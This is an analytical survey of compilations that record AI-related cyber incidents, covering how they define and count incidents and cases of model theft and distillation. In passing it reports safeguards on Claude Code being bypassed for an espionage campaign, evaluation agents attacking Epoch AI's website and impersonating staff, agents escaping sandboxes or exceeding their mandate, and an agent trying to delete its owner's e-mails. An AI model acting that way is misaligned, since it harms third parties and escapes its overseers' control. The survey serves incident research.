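# Case-Study Datasets of AI-Related Cyber Incidents

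## What these compilations are and who keeps them

A compilation of AI-related cyber incidents is a set of records, selected by one stated rule, of events in which somebody attacked an AI system, used AI to help attack something else, or ran an AI system that attacked a target on its own. Researchers, companies, volunteers and public bodies keep these compilations, nearly always drawing on published reports. They call them databases, datasets, archives, monitors or timelines, but the choice of name makes little difference. Few cover only cyber incidents, and those that do tend to be recent. Of the seven in the table below, two appeared in September and October 2026.

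*Incident 1263* is a fairly typical record in the AI Incident Database. It covers an espionage operation that Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, disclosed on 13 November 2025. According to the short description, a group with apparent links to the Chinese state, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, allegedly bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and then used it to automate 80–90% of a series of intrusions against roughly 30 targets. Separate fields list the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the parties harmed and the systems involved. The record also includes an incident date, the name of an editor (Daniel Atherton) and links to 34 reports, which range from Anthropic's own account to articles in which outside researchers doubted that the AI had worked so independently.

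Two of these fields need care. The incident date is the day of Anthropic's announcement, but Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September, according to the editor's note. Software classified the case's risk type as "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", which is an odd category for a series of network break-ins.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, also lists the operation in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), under the title *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025). The entry consists of an AI-written summary, a verdict that the event counts as an incident because harm had already occurred, a harm type ("economic/property") and a long list of news articles, three of them about an unrelated Anthropic post on political bias. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research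 centres for the US government, lists the operation in ATT&CK, its catalogue of attackers' methods, as a September 2025 campaign involving 26 techniques and sub-techniques. Of the three entries, only MITRE's itemises how the intruders got in. They used an attack program that Claude Code had tailored to a flaw that lets an outsider make a victim's server send requests on the outsider's behalf. All three entries go back to one document, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, so they and the dozens of articles behind them are not independent confirmation.

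### Basic terms

An incident is an event in which a system is attacked, misused or harmed. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has. A hazard is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so. A campaign is a connected series of attacks by one actor, which may have many victims.

Organizations that keep these compilations define their terms differently. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) reserves "AI incident" for actual harm and uses "AI hazard" for potential dangers. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, likewise describes AI incidents as events that harm individuals and society. Security staff use "incident" more loosely and often log failed intrusion attempts as incidents. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) uses different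 terms. Its *Database* defines a "report" as one concrete occurrence with evidence and a "vulnerability" as a recurring failure. An AVID report can therefore describe a flaw that no attacker ever used, such as one in the program DB-GPT that lets outsiders access restricted files.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses its own steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, a command line or an e-mail account.

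### Four kinds of event

Model theft means taking a model, or what is needed to reproduce it, without permission. The clearest case is copying a model's weights. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers against the provider's wishes, is a disputed case. Stolen access is different because the thief uses a model without taking it. Mynavi News (2026), a Japanese news site, reports that one archive holds 55 records of thieves using other people's credentials to run AI services at the account holders' expense.

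Sabotage is deliberate damage to an AI system, its data, its software or its development. Some attackers reach their target through a supplier, by tampering with a software package or a published model and waiting for others to install it.

In an AI-enabled attack, people carry out the attack and use AI for part of the work. GTG-1002 is one example, since human operators chose the targets, and many simpler cases also qualify. The earliest entry in *AI Hacking Incidents*, a website that tracks such attacks, is a fake kidnapping from April 2023 that used a cloned voice. The site also lists the deepfake video call to the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong. Neither involved breaking into a computer, so a reader who takes "hacking" literally would overcount computer break-ins.

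An agent-initiated attack is one that an AI agent carries out on a target that no human told it to attack. A possible example was at the top of the AI Incident Database in mid-November 2026, listed as Incident 1828. In late October, agents that the safety-testing firm Trajectory Labs was running in an evaluation attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated staff. Epoch had not approved the first of these events, and Trajectory had not notified Epoch of it. Classifying the case as one of the four kinds requires knowing what instructions the agents had, because the same attempts would be an AI-enabled attack if a person had ordered them.

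### The main compilations

Two of the compilations in the table cover all kinds of harm from AI. Anyone may submit a report to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and its editors index the submissions. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) takes its records from the news. Software groups a feed of more than 150,000 articles a day into events, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

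ATLAS and AVID come from computer security. ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, is MITRE's catalogue of ways to attack AI, illustrated with case studies. MITRE (2026) has moved it to monthly releases and created a way for outsiders to propose new case studies. AVID's maintainers say it differs from ATLAS by also covering unintended failures and by recording reproducible details down to the specific model or dataset.

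The other three follow cyber events and AI agents more closely. *AI Hacking Incidents* grades each attack by the strength of the evidence. Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026) is a timeline by Paolo Passeri, who has long published timelines of cyberattacks and began this one on 8 October 2026. The company FlashLabs opened the Orca AI Incident Archive two weeks earlier, on the AI gateway OrcaRouter. The newest count for ATLAS comes from EC-Council, which trains and certifies security staff.

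| Compilation | Keeper | Scope | Size, with date | How records get in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | Responsible AI Collaborative, a US non-profit | Harms and near harms from deployed AI | Incident numbers up to at least 1828 (mid-November 2026) | Anyone submits reports; editors index them |
| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) | OECD | Incidents and hazards of every sort that involve AI | About 19,565 (early December 2026) | Software groups and sorts news articles |
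| ATLAS case studies | MITRE | Attacks on AI systems | 57, according to EC-Council (August 2026) | Outsiders and MITRE's team propose them; MITRE issues monthly releases |
| AI Vulnerability Database | AVID | Failures of general-purpose AI models, tools and agents | 277 reports added in the 2026 release | Imports of known software flaws, results of automated tests, reports from companies and the public |
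| *AI Hacking Incidents* | The website's editors | Cyberattacks since 2023 with stated or credibly suspected use of AI | 289 (17 November 2026) | Editors search published reports; outsiders send in cases and corrections |
| Rogue AI Agents | Paolo Passeri, Hackmageddon | Agents that escaped a sandbox, exceeded their mandate or acted without authorization | Live count, refreshed at every visit (since October 2026) | Passeri adds reported events |
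| Orca AI Incident Archive | FlashLabs, with OrcaRouter's developer Continuum AI | Security cases that involve AI agents | 354, according to Mynavi News (23 September 2026) | The keepers collect reported cases and fill in past months as they learn more |

The sizes in the table measure different things. Mynavi News classifies the 354 records in the Orca archive as 138 incidents, 85 pieces of research, 70 policy items, 46 vulnerabilities and 15 threat reports. Only 127 of the records have confirmed damage. AIM's total includes both incidents and hazards, on subjects ranging from copyright suits to self-driving cars. That total is also growing quickly. An OECD count whose newest entry was dated 10 November 2026 stood at about 18,935, so about 630 entries were added in roughly three weeks. The AIID figure is the highest number displayed, and a count of live records could be lower. ATLAS is small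 because MITRE selects cases that illustrate a technique and doesn't try to record every incident. It has still grown from 33 case studies in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025).

Adding the compilations' sizes together would count some incidents more than once. GTG-1002, for example, would appear two or three times. *AI Hacking Incidents* relies solely on another incident database for 31 of its 289 cases. MIT's tracker has no records of its own and uses a language model to read the AIID's reports and grade each incident by the severity of its harm.

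Smaller lists cover only AI agents. The *Agent Incident Registry*, kept by the security company Enkrypt AI, separates harm that a real party suffered from researchers' demonstrations that harm was possible. Enkrypt AI says most public lists mix the two, which makes their counts meaningless. That is too harsh on lists like Orca's, which label the types so that users can separate them, but it is a good reason to check what a headline number includes. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, combines public cases with some from METR's own evaluations. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or never noticed.

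### Where the practice comes from, and what users want from it

These compilations are modeled on records kept in aviation and computer security. Airlines and investigators record accidents and near misses in shared files, so that a fault found in one aircraft can be fixed in others. In computer security, the CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly known flaw a fixed number that scanners, warnings and research papers can all use to refer to it. Breach databases serve a similar purpose for break-ins and data leaks. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) adds nuclear power, medicine and the monitoring of drug side effects to the list of fields that such records made safer. It also notes that AI, by comparison, lacks institutions that make reporting consistent.

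Sean McGregor brought the idea to AI with the AI Incident Database (AIID). In a note for the AIID written eight years after he set out to build it, he recalls starting with help from the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society body, and later founding the Responsible AI Collaborative with others to look after the project. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2021), his founding paper, argues that mature industries such as aviation collect records of their failures to avoid repeating them, and that AI developers had no such collection. McGregor intended the database to cover AI failures in general, and it still does.

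Users have more specific needs. A security team wants material for a threat model, which describes who might attack a system, how and why. Testers want real scenarios that they can try on their own systems before an attacker does. For both, one well-documented case may be more useful than a hundred thin ones, and MITRE's breakdown of GTG-1002 serves them better than the AIID's. Enkrypt AI says its registry is also for standards bodies, regulators and insurers. To set a price, an insurer needs to know how often a loss occurs among policyholders and how much it costs. A list of incidents can help with the cost but not the frequency, because it leaves out companies that ran the same systems without trouble.

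Policymakers mostly ask how harms are changing over time. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed people at government safety institutes, companies, universities and civil-society groups, who repeatedly said they wanted to know which harms were becoming more frequent or more severe, and which mattered in their own line of work. The OECD built AIM partly to supply this kind of evidence.

### What the general databases miss

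Cyber incidents make up a small part of general databases of AI harm. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 148 new incident numbers in the AIID between May and July 2026 and places 11 of them under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Those 11 include an agent that tried to delete its owner's e-mails and a security company's faulty threat report, neither of which was an attack. Atherton cautions that such groupings partly reflect what the editors chose to research, so the count doesn't show how rare cyber incidents are. In the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), cyberattacks are one of 14 themes. Both databases rely heavily on the news, which favours dramatic events reported in English, as Mengesha and colleagues note. News reports will seldom cover a flaw that a company quietly repaired or a model that someone quietly copied. The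 databases' fields were also designed for other purposes. The OECD's AIM, for example, lists the AI's task in the GTG-1002 operation as "content generation".

Breach databases have the opposite defect. They have fields for how the attacker got in, what data was lost and the victim's industry, but victims usually can't tell whether the attacker used AI, since a phishing email looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. The telecoms company Verizon publishes one of the best-known annual studies of breaches, and its 2025 edition relied on AI platforms' own reports for attackers' use of generative AI, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Breach databases also leave out cases that are not breaches in the ordinary sense. For example, a rival who distils a model by asking it millions of questions may violate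 its terms of use without breaking into any system.

Some of the general resources have begun to cover AI-related attacks. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that the October 2026 release of ATT&CK added AI-related techniques and a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. That entry and the one for GTG-1002 both describe attacks directed by people. An agent that picks its own target is harder to fit into a catalogue designed to describe adversaries.

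## What counts as one AI-related cyber incident

The number of AI-related cyber incidents in a compilation depends on whether its compilers count flaws or only actual events, how large a part they require AI to have played, and how they separate one incident from the next. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025, and the definitions behind the two large general databases, the AIID and the OECD's AIM, differ on nearly every point.

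### The AIID and OECD definitions

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD uses "incident" only for actual harm and "hazard" for something that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident".

| Point of comparison | AIID | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of harm | "alleged" harm is enough | No matching word |
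| Harm that did not occur | A "near harm event" is an incident | What "could plausibly lead to" harm is a hazard |
| AI's part | "an AI system is implicated" | "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" |
| Unit | "event" | "an event, circumstance or series of events" |
| What can suffer harm | "people, property, or the environment" | Health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities, the environment |

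The word "alleged" let the AIID list GTG-1002 based on Anthropic's account, without deciding whether that account was right. Atherton and McGregor state that the database "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim". An AIID total therefore counts public allegations, some much better supported than others.

Whether a near miss counts as an incident depends on the definition. Suppose a caller with a cloned voice persuades a victim to transfer money, but a bank employee stops the transfer. Atherton and McGregor treat this as near harm, so it is an incident. Under the OECD's wording it seems to be a hazard, since nobody lost anything.

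The AIID's "near harm" is also much narrower than the OECD's "hazard". A near harm requires that a chain of events was already under way and that something outside the AI system interrupted it. If a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually doesn't qualify, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. A hazard needs only a plausible path to harm, and a "circumstance" such as a badly protected server may be enough.

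The AIID files unexploited flaws separately as "issues". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes the editors' backlog of submissions that reported risks but no harmful event. One was a news story about altered street signs that could fool image-recognition software. It was not an incident because nobody had yet exploited the weakness.

Model theft fits the OECD's list of harms more easily than it fits AIID's criteria, because the OECD list includes breaches of laws that protect intellectual property. AIID editors would have to treat a stolen model as harmed property, which Atherton and McGregor allow by including "intangible property".

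### An attack or only a flaw

Of the Orca archive's 354 records, only 39% are incidents and 127 have confirmed damage. The archive sorts its records into 12 attack types, according to Mynavi News. The largest is governance and policy, with 65 records about regulators and vendors. Forty records concern exposed agent infrastructure, such as administration pages that anyone on the internet could open. A record can have several types, so the counts for the nine types that Mynavi News lists add up to 376, more than the number of records.

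The figure of 127 is better read as a minimum for the harmful cases in the archive than as a full count of them. A case without confirmed damage may have been harmless, or the victim may not have disclosed the damage.

A much larger collection consists almost entirely of flaws. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has a Top 10 for applications built on large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared the experts' ranking of those risks with 7,714 "incidents", of which they could give 6,639 a usable label. Of the labelled records, 6,297 (95%) come from three databases of software vulnerabilities (CVE, GitHub's security advisories and OSV). The other 342 come from AIAAIC, a database of harms and controversies involving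 AI.

Lambros and Wilson describe each record as an account of "something that went wrong". For a vulnerability entry, this usually means that somebody found and reported a flaw, though some advisories mention real attacks. Under the AIID's rules, most of the 6,297 entries would count as issues, not incidents. The 342 AIAAIC records are a better starting point for finding events with victims, but many of them, such as cases of algorithmic discrimination, have nothing to do with cyberattacks.

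In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read, so that the model follows them. Experts rank it first among the risks, but it ranks 12th in the incident data (90% interval 4th to 18th). Lambros and Wilson suggest that defences mostly hold, so fewer successful attacks become public. This explanation would be reasonable for a record of attacks, but the corpus records software flaws, so the low rank could equally mean that people seldom report prompt injection as a defect of a particular product. Overall, the two rankings barely agree. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.20 (90% interval −0.16 to 0.57). Lambros and Wilson accept that the incident data are noisy and give them only a quarter of the weight in their combined ranking.

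Researchers' demonstrations are harder to spot than software flaws because they are often written up as attacks. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024) reports 23 case studies, "both real-world and theoretical proof of concepts", although its table has 22 rows. Each row gives an incident date, an actor and a target. In 17 of them, the actor was a researcher or a red team (people who attack a system to test it). For example, Microsoft's red team disrupted an internal Microsoft service, and Kaspersky's researchers got malicious files past Kaspersky's own malware detector. In another row, researchers at Brown University rebuilt OpenAI's language model GPT-2 from published information, without breaking into anything, before OpenAI had released the full version.

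Five cases remain:

- A man wearing wigs got past the identity checks of the company ID.me and collected at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits.
- Two people in China defeated a tax office's face recognition in a fraud worth $77 million.
- An unknown attacker slipped a malicious package into a pre-release version of PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models.
- Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse.
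- Someone flooded the malware-sharing platform VirusTotal with altered samples.

A strict count would cut the set by more than three quarters. The study found few real cases, which was a reason to count more broadly.

The British set overlaps with MITRE's ATLAS. Its cases on mobile-app backdoors and Kaspersky's detector have the same titles as two case studies that MITRE (2021) added that October. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) openly describes a batch of new cases as based on "real-world attacks or realistic red teaming exercises". Other descriptions leave out the exercises. For example, *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary page by the training company CyberDefenders, calls the case studies "real attacks on real systems, not hypotheticals".

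The same mistake underlies a claim about which models attackers prefer. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) collected 93 threats and concluded that convolutional neural networks, which are best known for recognising images, are among the most targeted models. But 55 of those threats came from academic papers, 26 from ATLAS, which the study treats as a source of real-world incidents, and 12 from the AIID. Image classifiers have long been a standard subject for laboratory attacks, so the ranking may mostly reflect what researchers chose to study. The study also lists GPT-2 as a convolutional network, although it is a language model with a different design.

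*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports the same finding from a study of "89 real-world ML [machine learning] attack scenarios" in ATLAS and the AIID. Foundjem and colleagues took only 38 threats from those two sources, so many of the 89 probably came from academic papers as well. The claim that real adversaries favour convolutional networks has little support without a separate count of their attacks.

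### How large a part AI must play

Atherton and McGregor ask editors to consider whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. AI need not be the only cause or even the main one. But if a company's AI programme leaks employee data because of ordinary faulty access controls, the case falls outside the AIID, because AI was the programme's purpose but not a cause of the leak.

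The PyTorch case shows how hard it can be to classify a cyber incident as AI-related. In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store of Python software, under the same name as a component that PyTorch needed. Computers installing the pre-release version of PyTorch downloaded the attacker's package, which exposed confidential data. The same method can work on any kind of software, and no AI model played a part in the attack, so the case seems to fail the AIID's test. Someone listing attacks on AI developers would still have good reason to include it.

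Stolen model weights raise the same problem. A thief with someone's password can copy the file without running the model. The framework for classifying AI harm from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) requires four elements, according to Krawczyk and colleagues: someone who suffered harm, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link to that system's behaviour. A theft of weights lacks the last element. Requiring that link makes sense for a database about what AI does to people, but a compilation of cyber incidents also has to include cases in which AI is only the target.

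When people use AI to attack something else, it is hard to decide how much the AI must have contributed for the incident to count. A fraudster could have written most phishing messages without AI. One editor might leave out a scam e-mail that a chatbot had polished because the victim would have fallen for a clumsier version. Another might include it because the chatbot let the sender write convincingly in a language he didn't speak. Both could be applying the AIID's question correctly. The OECD's wording sets a lower bar, because the "use" of an AI system is enough if it leads to harm.

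Searching by keyword applies an even looser standard. Lambros and Wilson searched vulnerability databases with AI-related keywords, which also matched software that merely mentioned "AI" or "machine learning". Of their 6,639 labelled records, 2,394 (36%) fitted none of the 20 risk categories they were testing. At least 2,052 of these must be from the vulnerability databases, because AIAAIC, the source of stories about harms such as face recognition misidentifying people and hiring tools discriminating, supplied only 342 records in all. Most of the 2,394 therefore cannot be real harms from other kinds of AI, as Lambros and Wilson describe them.

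### Victim, campaign or news story

One AIM entry counts a company's annual threat report as an incident. OECD's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes* summarises the security company CrowdStrike's 2026 report, including its figure for the growth of AI-enabled attacks and an average "breakout time" of 29 minutes, which is how long intruders took to move from the first computer they entered to others. AIM's software labelled the entry an "AI Incident" because the harms included theft and data breaches and AI's role was "pivotal".

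CrowdStrike's figures were based on actual attacks, but the entry's summary doesn't identify a victim, an attacker or the date of an attack. The entry would count as one incident however many attacks CrowdStrike had seen. If AIM also has entries for some of the individual attacks, those attacks are counted twice. Atherton and McGregor would have editors file such a source as an issue rather than an incident, unless it described identifiable events.

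A continuing news story can also produce several entries. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that became popular in early 2026. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (2026), dated 30 January, covers more than 1,800 exposed installations that leaked passwords and other sensitive data. OECD's *Global Security Risks and Attacks Linked to OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), dated 1 April, covers malicious plug-ins, prompt injections and the bans that followed. Each entry combines many separate events. Counting each installation separately would turn the January entry into more than 1,800 incidents. That could be just as misleading, because "leaked" may mean only that the data was publicly accessible.

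The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists GTG-1002 as a single incident, but counting by target would give about thirty. Counting only successful break-ins would require knowing how many there were. Atherton and McGregor's rules would allow one entry for the campaign and another for each target, but only if each smaller event were separately documented and useful to look up. A target that nobody has publicly identified can hardly meet that condition. The count therefore depends partly on how much the victims, or the company reporting the attack, disclose.

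AI Incident Database (AIID) editors made the opposite choice for two break-ins by Anthropic's models during security evaluations, and gave each its own entry. The database's *AI agent system developers* page lists them as Incidents 1627 and 1628, both dated 30 July 2026. This is sensible because the two cases involved different models, victims and methods. But Incident 1627 covers four runs of one model against the same company, which a stricter compiler might count as four incidents. A tally of AIID entries gives the two evaluation accidents twice the weight of an espionage campaign against thirty organisations, which has a single entry.

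No single unit of counting suits every user. An insurer would count victims, because each may make a claim. Someone studying attackers would rather count campaigns, since one group with hundreds of victims could otherwise dominate the data. Dataset maintainers could serve both by keeping one record per campaign and adding a field for the number of known victims.

### Wide and narrow definitions

The argument for a wide definition is that it loses no information, since anyone who wants only real attacks can filter out the rest. A flaw that nobody has exploited today may be the way into a system next month, and near misses can teach the same lessons as disasters without the damage. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* includes near misses in its working definition and lists uses for reports beyond counting, such as spotting new risks and checking whether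 safety measures work.

In practice, filtering is often impossible because it requires accurate labels on every record. Krawczyk and colleagues found that the AIID's optional classification fields are filled in inconsistently, and most entries have only the basic fields. Labels can also be wrong. When Lambros and Wilson checked the labels that language models had assigned to their corpus, between 13% and 93% were correct, depending on the category. People who quote a total also often omit the labels, as happened with the ATLAS case studies.

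Enkrypt AI argues for a narrow definition and dismisses mixed counts as meaningless. A count limited to real harm does have a clearer meaning, but it depends on somebody discovering the harm and making it public. Enkrypt AI concedes that its counts "track who publishes, not who gets attacked", which seriously limits what even a narrow count can mean. A narrow collection would also leave out the demonstrations and near misses that security teams use to prepare.

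Enkrypt AI's registry accepts attacks seen in the wild, failures without an attacker, disclosed vulnerabilities and research demonstrations, and it records separately whether a real party suffered harm. This is better than using a single definition, provided that the registry's keepers fill in the harm field for every record and publish the number of records with harm next to the total. A first step for the OWASP corpus would be to report its 6,297 vulnerability records and 342 records of harms and controversies separately rather than as a single count of "incidents".

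## Model theft

Published cases of model theft differ widely in what was taken and how it was proven. Thieves may copy a model's weights, take designs and other secrets from its developer, or imitate the model by training another one on its answers. Only copying the weights gives them the model itself. In the best-documented cases, a jury convicted an engineer, a chief executive admitted a leak, and a company accused its competitors based on logs that outsiders cannot inspect.

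### Copied and leaked weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the files. Another user then proposed adding the link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, supposedly to save Meta bandwidth. Meta told The Verge that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but it stood by its way of releasing models. It also asked websites to remove copies. Nobody seems to have publicly identified the leaker. Approved researchers could easily confirm the leak by comparing the downloaded files with their own.

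The French developer Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. An anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and others noticed that its answers resembled those of a Mistral model normally available only through a paid service. A few days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that had been watermarked and quantised (compressed by storing each weight less precisely). Mistral had built it on Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had already published. Mensch suggested that the uploader consider crediting Mistral, but didn't demand that they take the files down.

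No one has shown that either leak involved a break-in. The Mistral leaker's employer had the file legitimately, and the LLaMA leaker probably got the weights from Meta, perhaps by giving false details in an application. A database limited to intrusions would therefore omit both cases. They still fit the definition of model theft, because the leakers published the weights, and other people downloaded them, without permission. The result for the owner is also much the same as after a break-in, since nobody can recall the copies. But the two leaks are poor evidence of how well companies protect weights they don't share.

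### Trade secrets: Linwei Ding and Google

The best-documented case of an insider taking an AI developer's secrets is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The 2024 indictment alleges that he pasted material from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

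While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company and then founded his own, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, an intern used Ding's identification card to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China promoting Zhisuan.

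The alleged size of the theft changed as the case went on. In March 2024, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced four counts of trade-secret theft and put the number of stolen files at more than 500. A new indictment in February 2025 raised the charges to seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. The Wire China reports that prosecutors alleged the theft of 105 trade secrets and more than 1,200 documents totalling over 14,000 pages. The figure of 2,000 pages comes from the Justice Department's summary of the trial evidence, so it is the best one for recording what prosecutors proved.

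A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026. On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, let the seven trade-secret counts stand but threw out the seven espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he found prosecutors had too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

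On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low for what Ding had done. Ding must also pay Google almost $190,000 in restitution. The reported fine varies. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives it as $25,000.

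The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026).

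A database editor relying on the January press release would have recorded the case as espionage for China, but one writing in September would have recorded it as an employee stealing his employer's secrets while building a start-up. The seriousness of the theft is also hard to code. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the August ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", but at the sentencing 12 days later Chhabria called it systematic and brazen.

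It is also debatable whether Ding's case is model theft. The Justice Department lists secrets about Google's custom chips, a network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training and running models, but it doesn't list model weights. Someone with these documents would know more about building the data centre but would still need training data, a training method and a lot of money to reproduce one of Google's models. The case isn't model theft under a strict definition, but a compilation can reasonably include it if it states what Ding took.

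### Imitating a model through its answers

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with the model. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which one busy programmer could reach, so the pattern is visible only across many accounts.

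Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the labs got access through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. The labs then sent huge numbers of similar prompts about a narrow skill, such as coding, and collected the answers as training material. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, since a model can learn more from worked steps than from a bare result. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error.

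Anthropic based its attributions on IP addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This evidence is fairly detailed, but the post doesn't include the logs. One of the reseller networks also mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, so Anthropic must have used some judgement in deciding which exchanges to count.

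DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges, and MiniMax for about four fifths. In September 2026, Anthropic published much larger figures, which EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) summarises. The daily averages in the table are those figures divided by the number of days.

| Developer | Exchanges in February post | Exchanges in September report | Period of September figure | Average per day |
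|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
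| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given by EconoTimes | | |

DeepSeek's count rose about eightyfold between the two publications. Some of that may be real growth, but Anthropic had also been working on its detection methods, and the 14 days in July may have been unusually busy. The counts are also a poor measure of how much the developers gained, since one exchange can be a short question or a long programming task, and a developer may discard most of the answers.

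### What the US government has alleged

The White House took up the accusation on 23 April 2026 in NSTM-4, a memorandum to federal agencies. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) describes the memorandum as addressing industrial-scale campaigns that combine proxy accounts with jailbreaking (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). Michael Kratsios, the science adviser who signed it, blamed foreign entities "principally based in China" (Associated Press, 2026) and promised to work with American companies to identify the campaigns. A day earlier, a House committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the bill would require the government to assess such campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against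 them.

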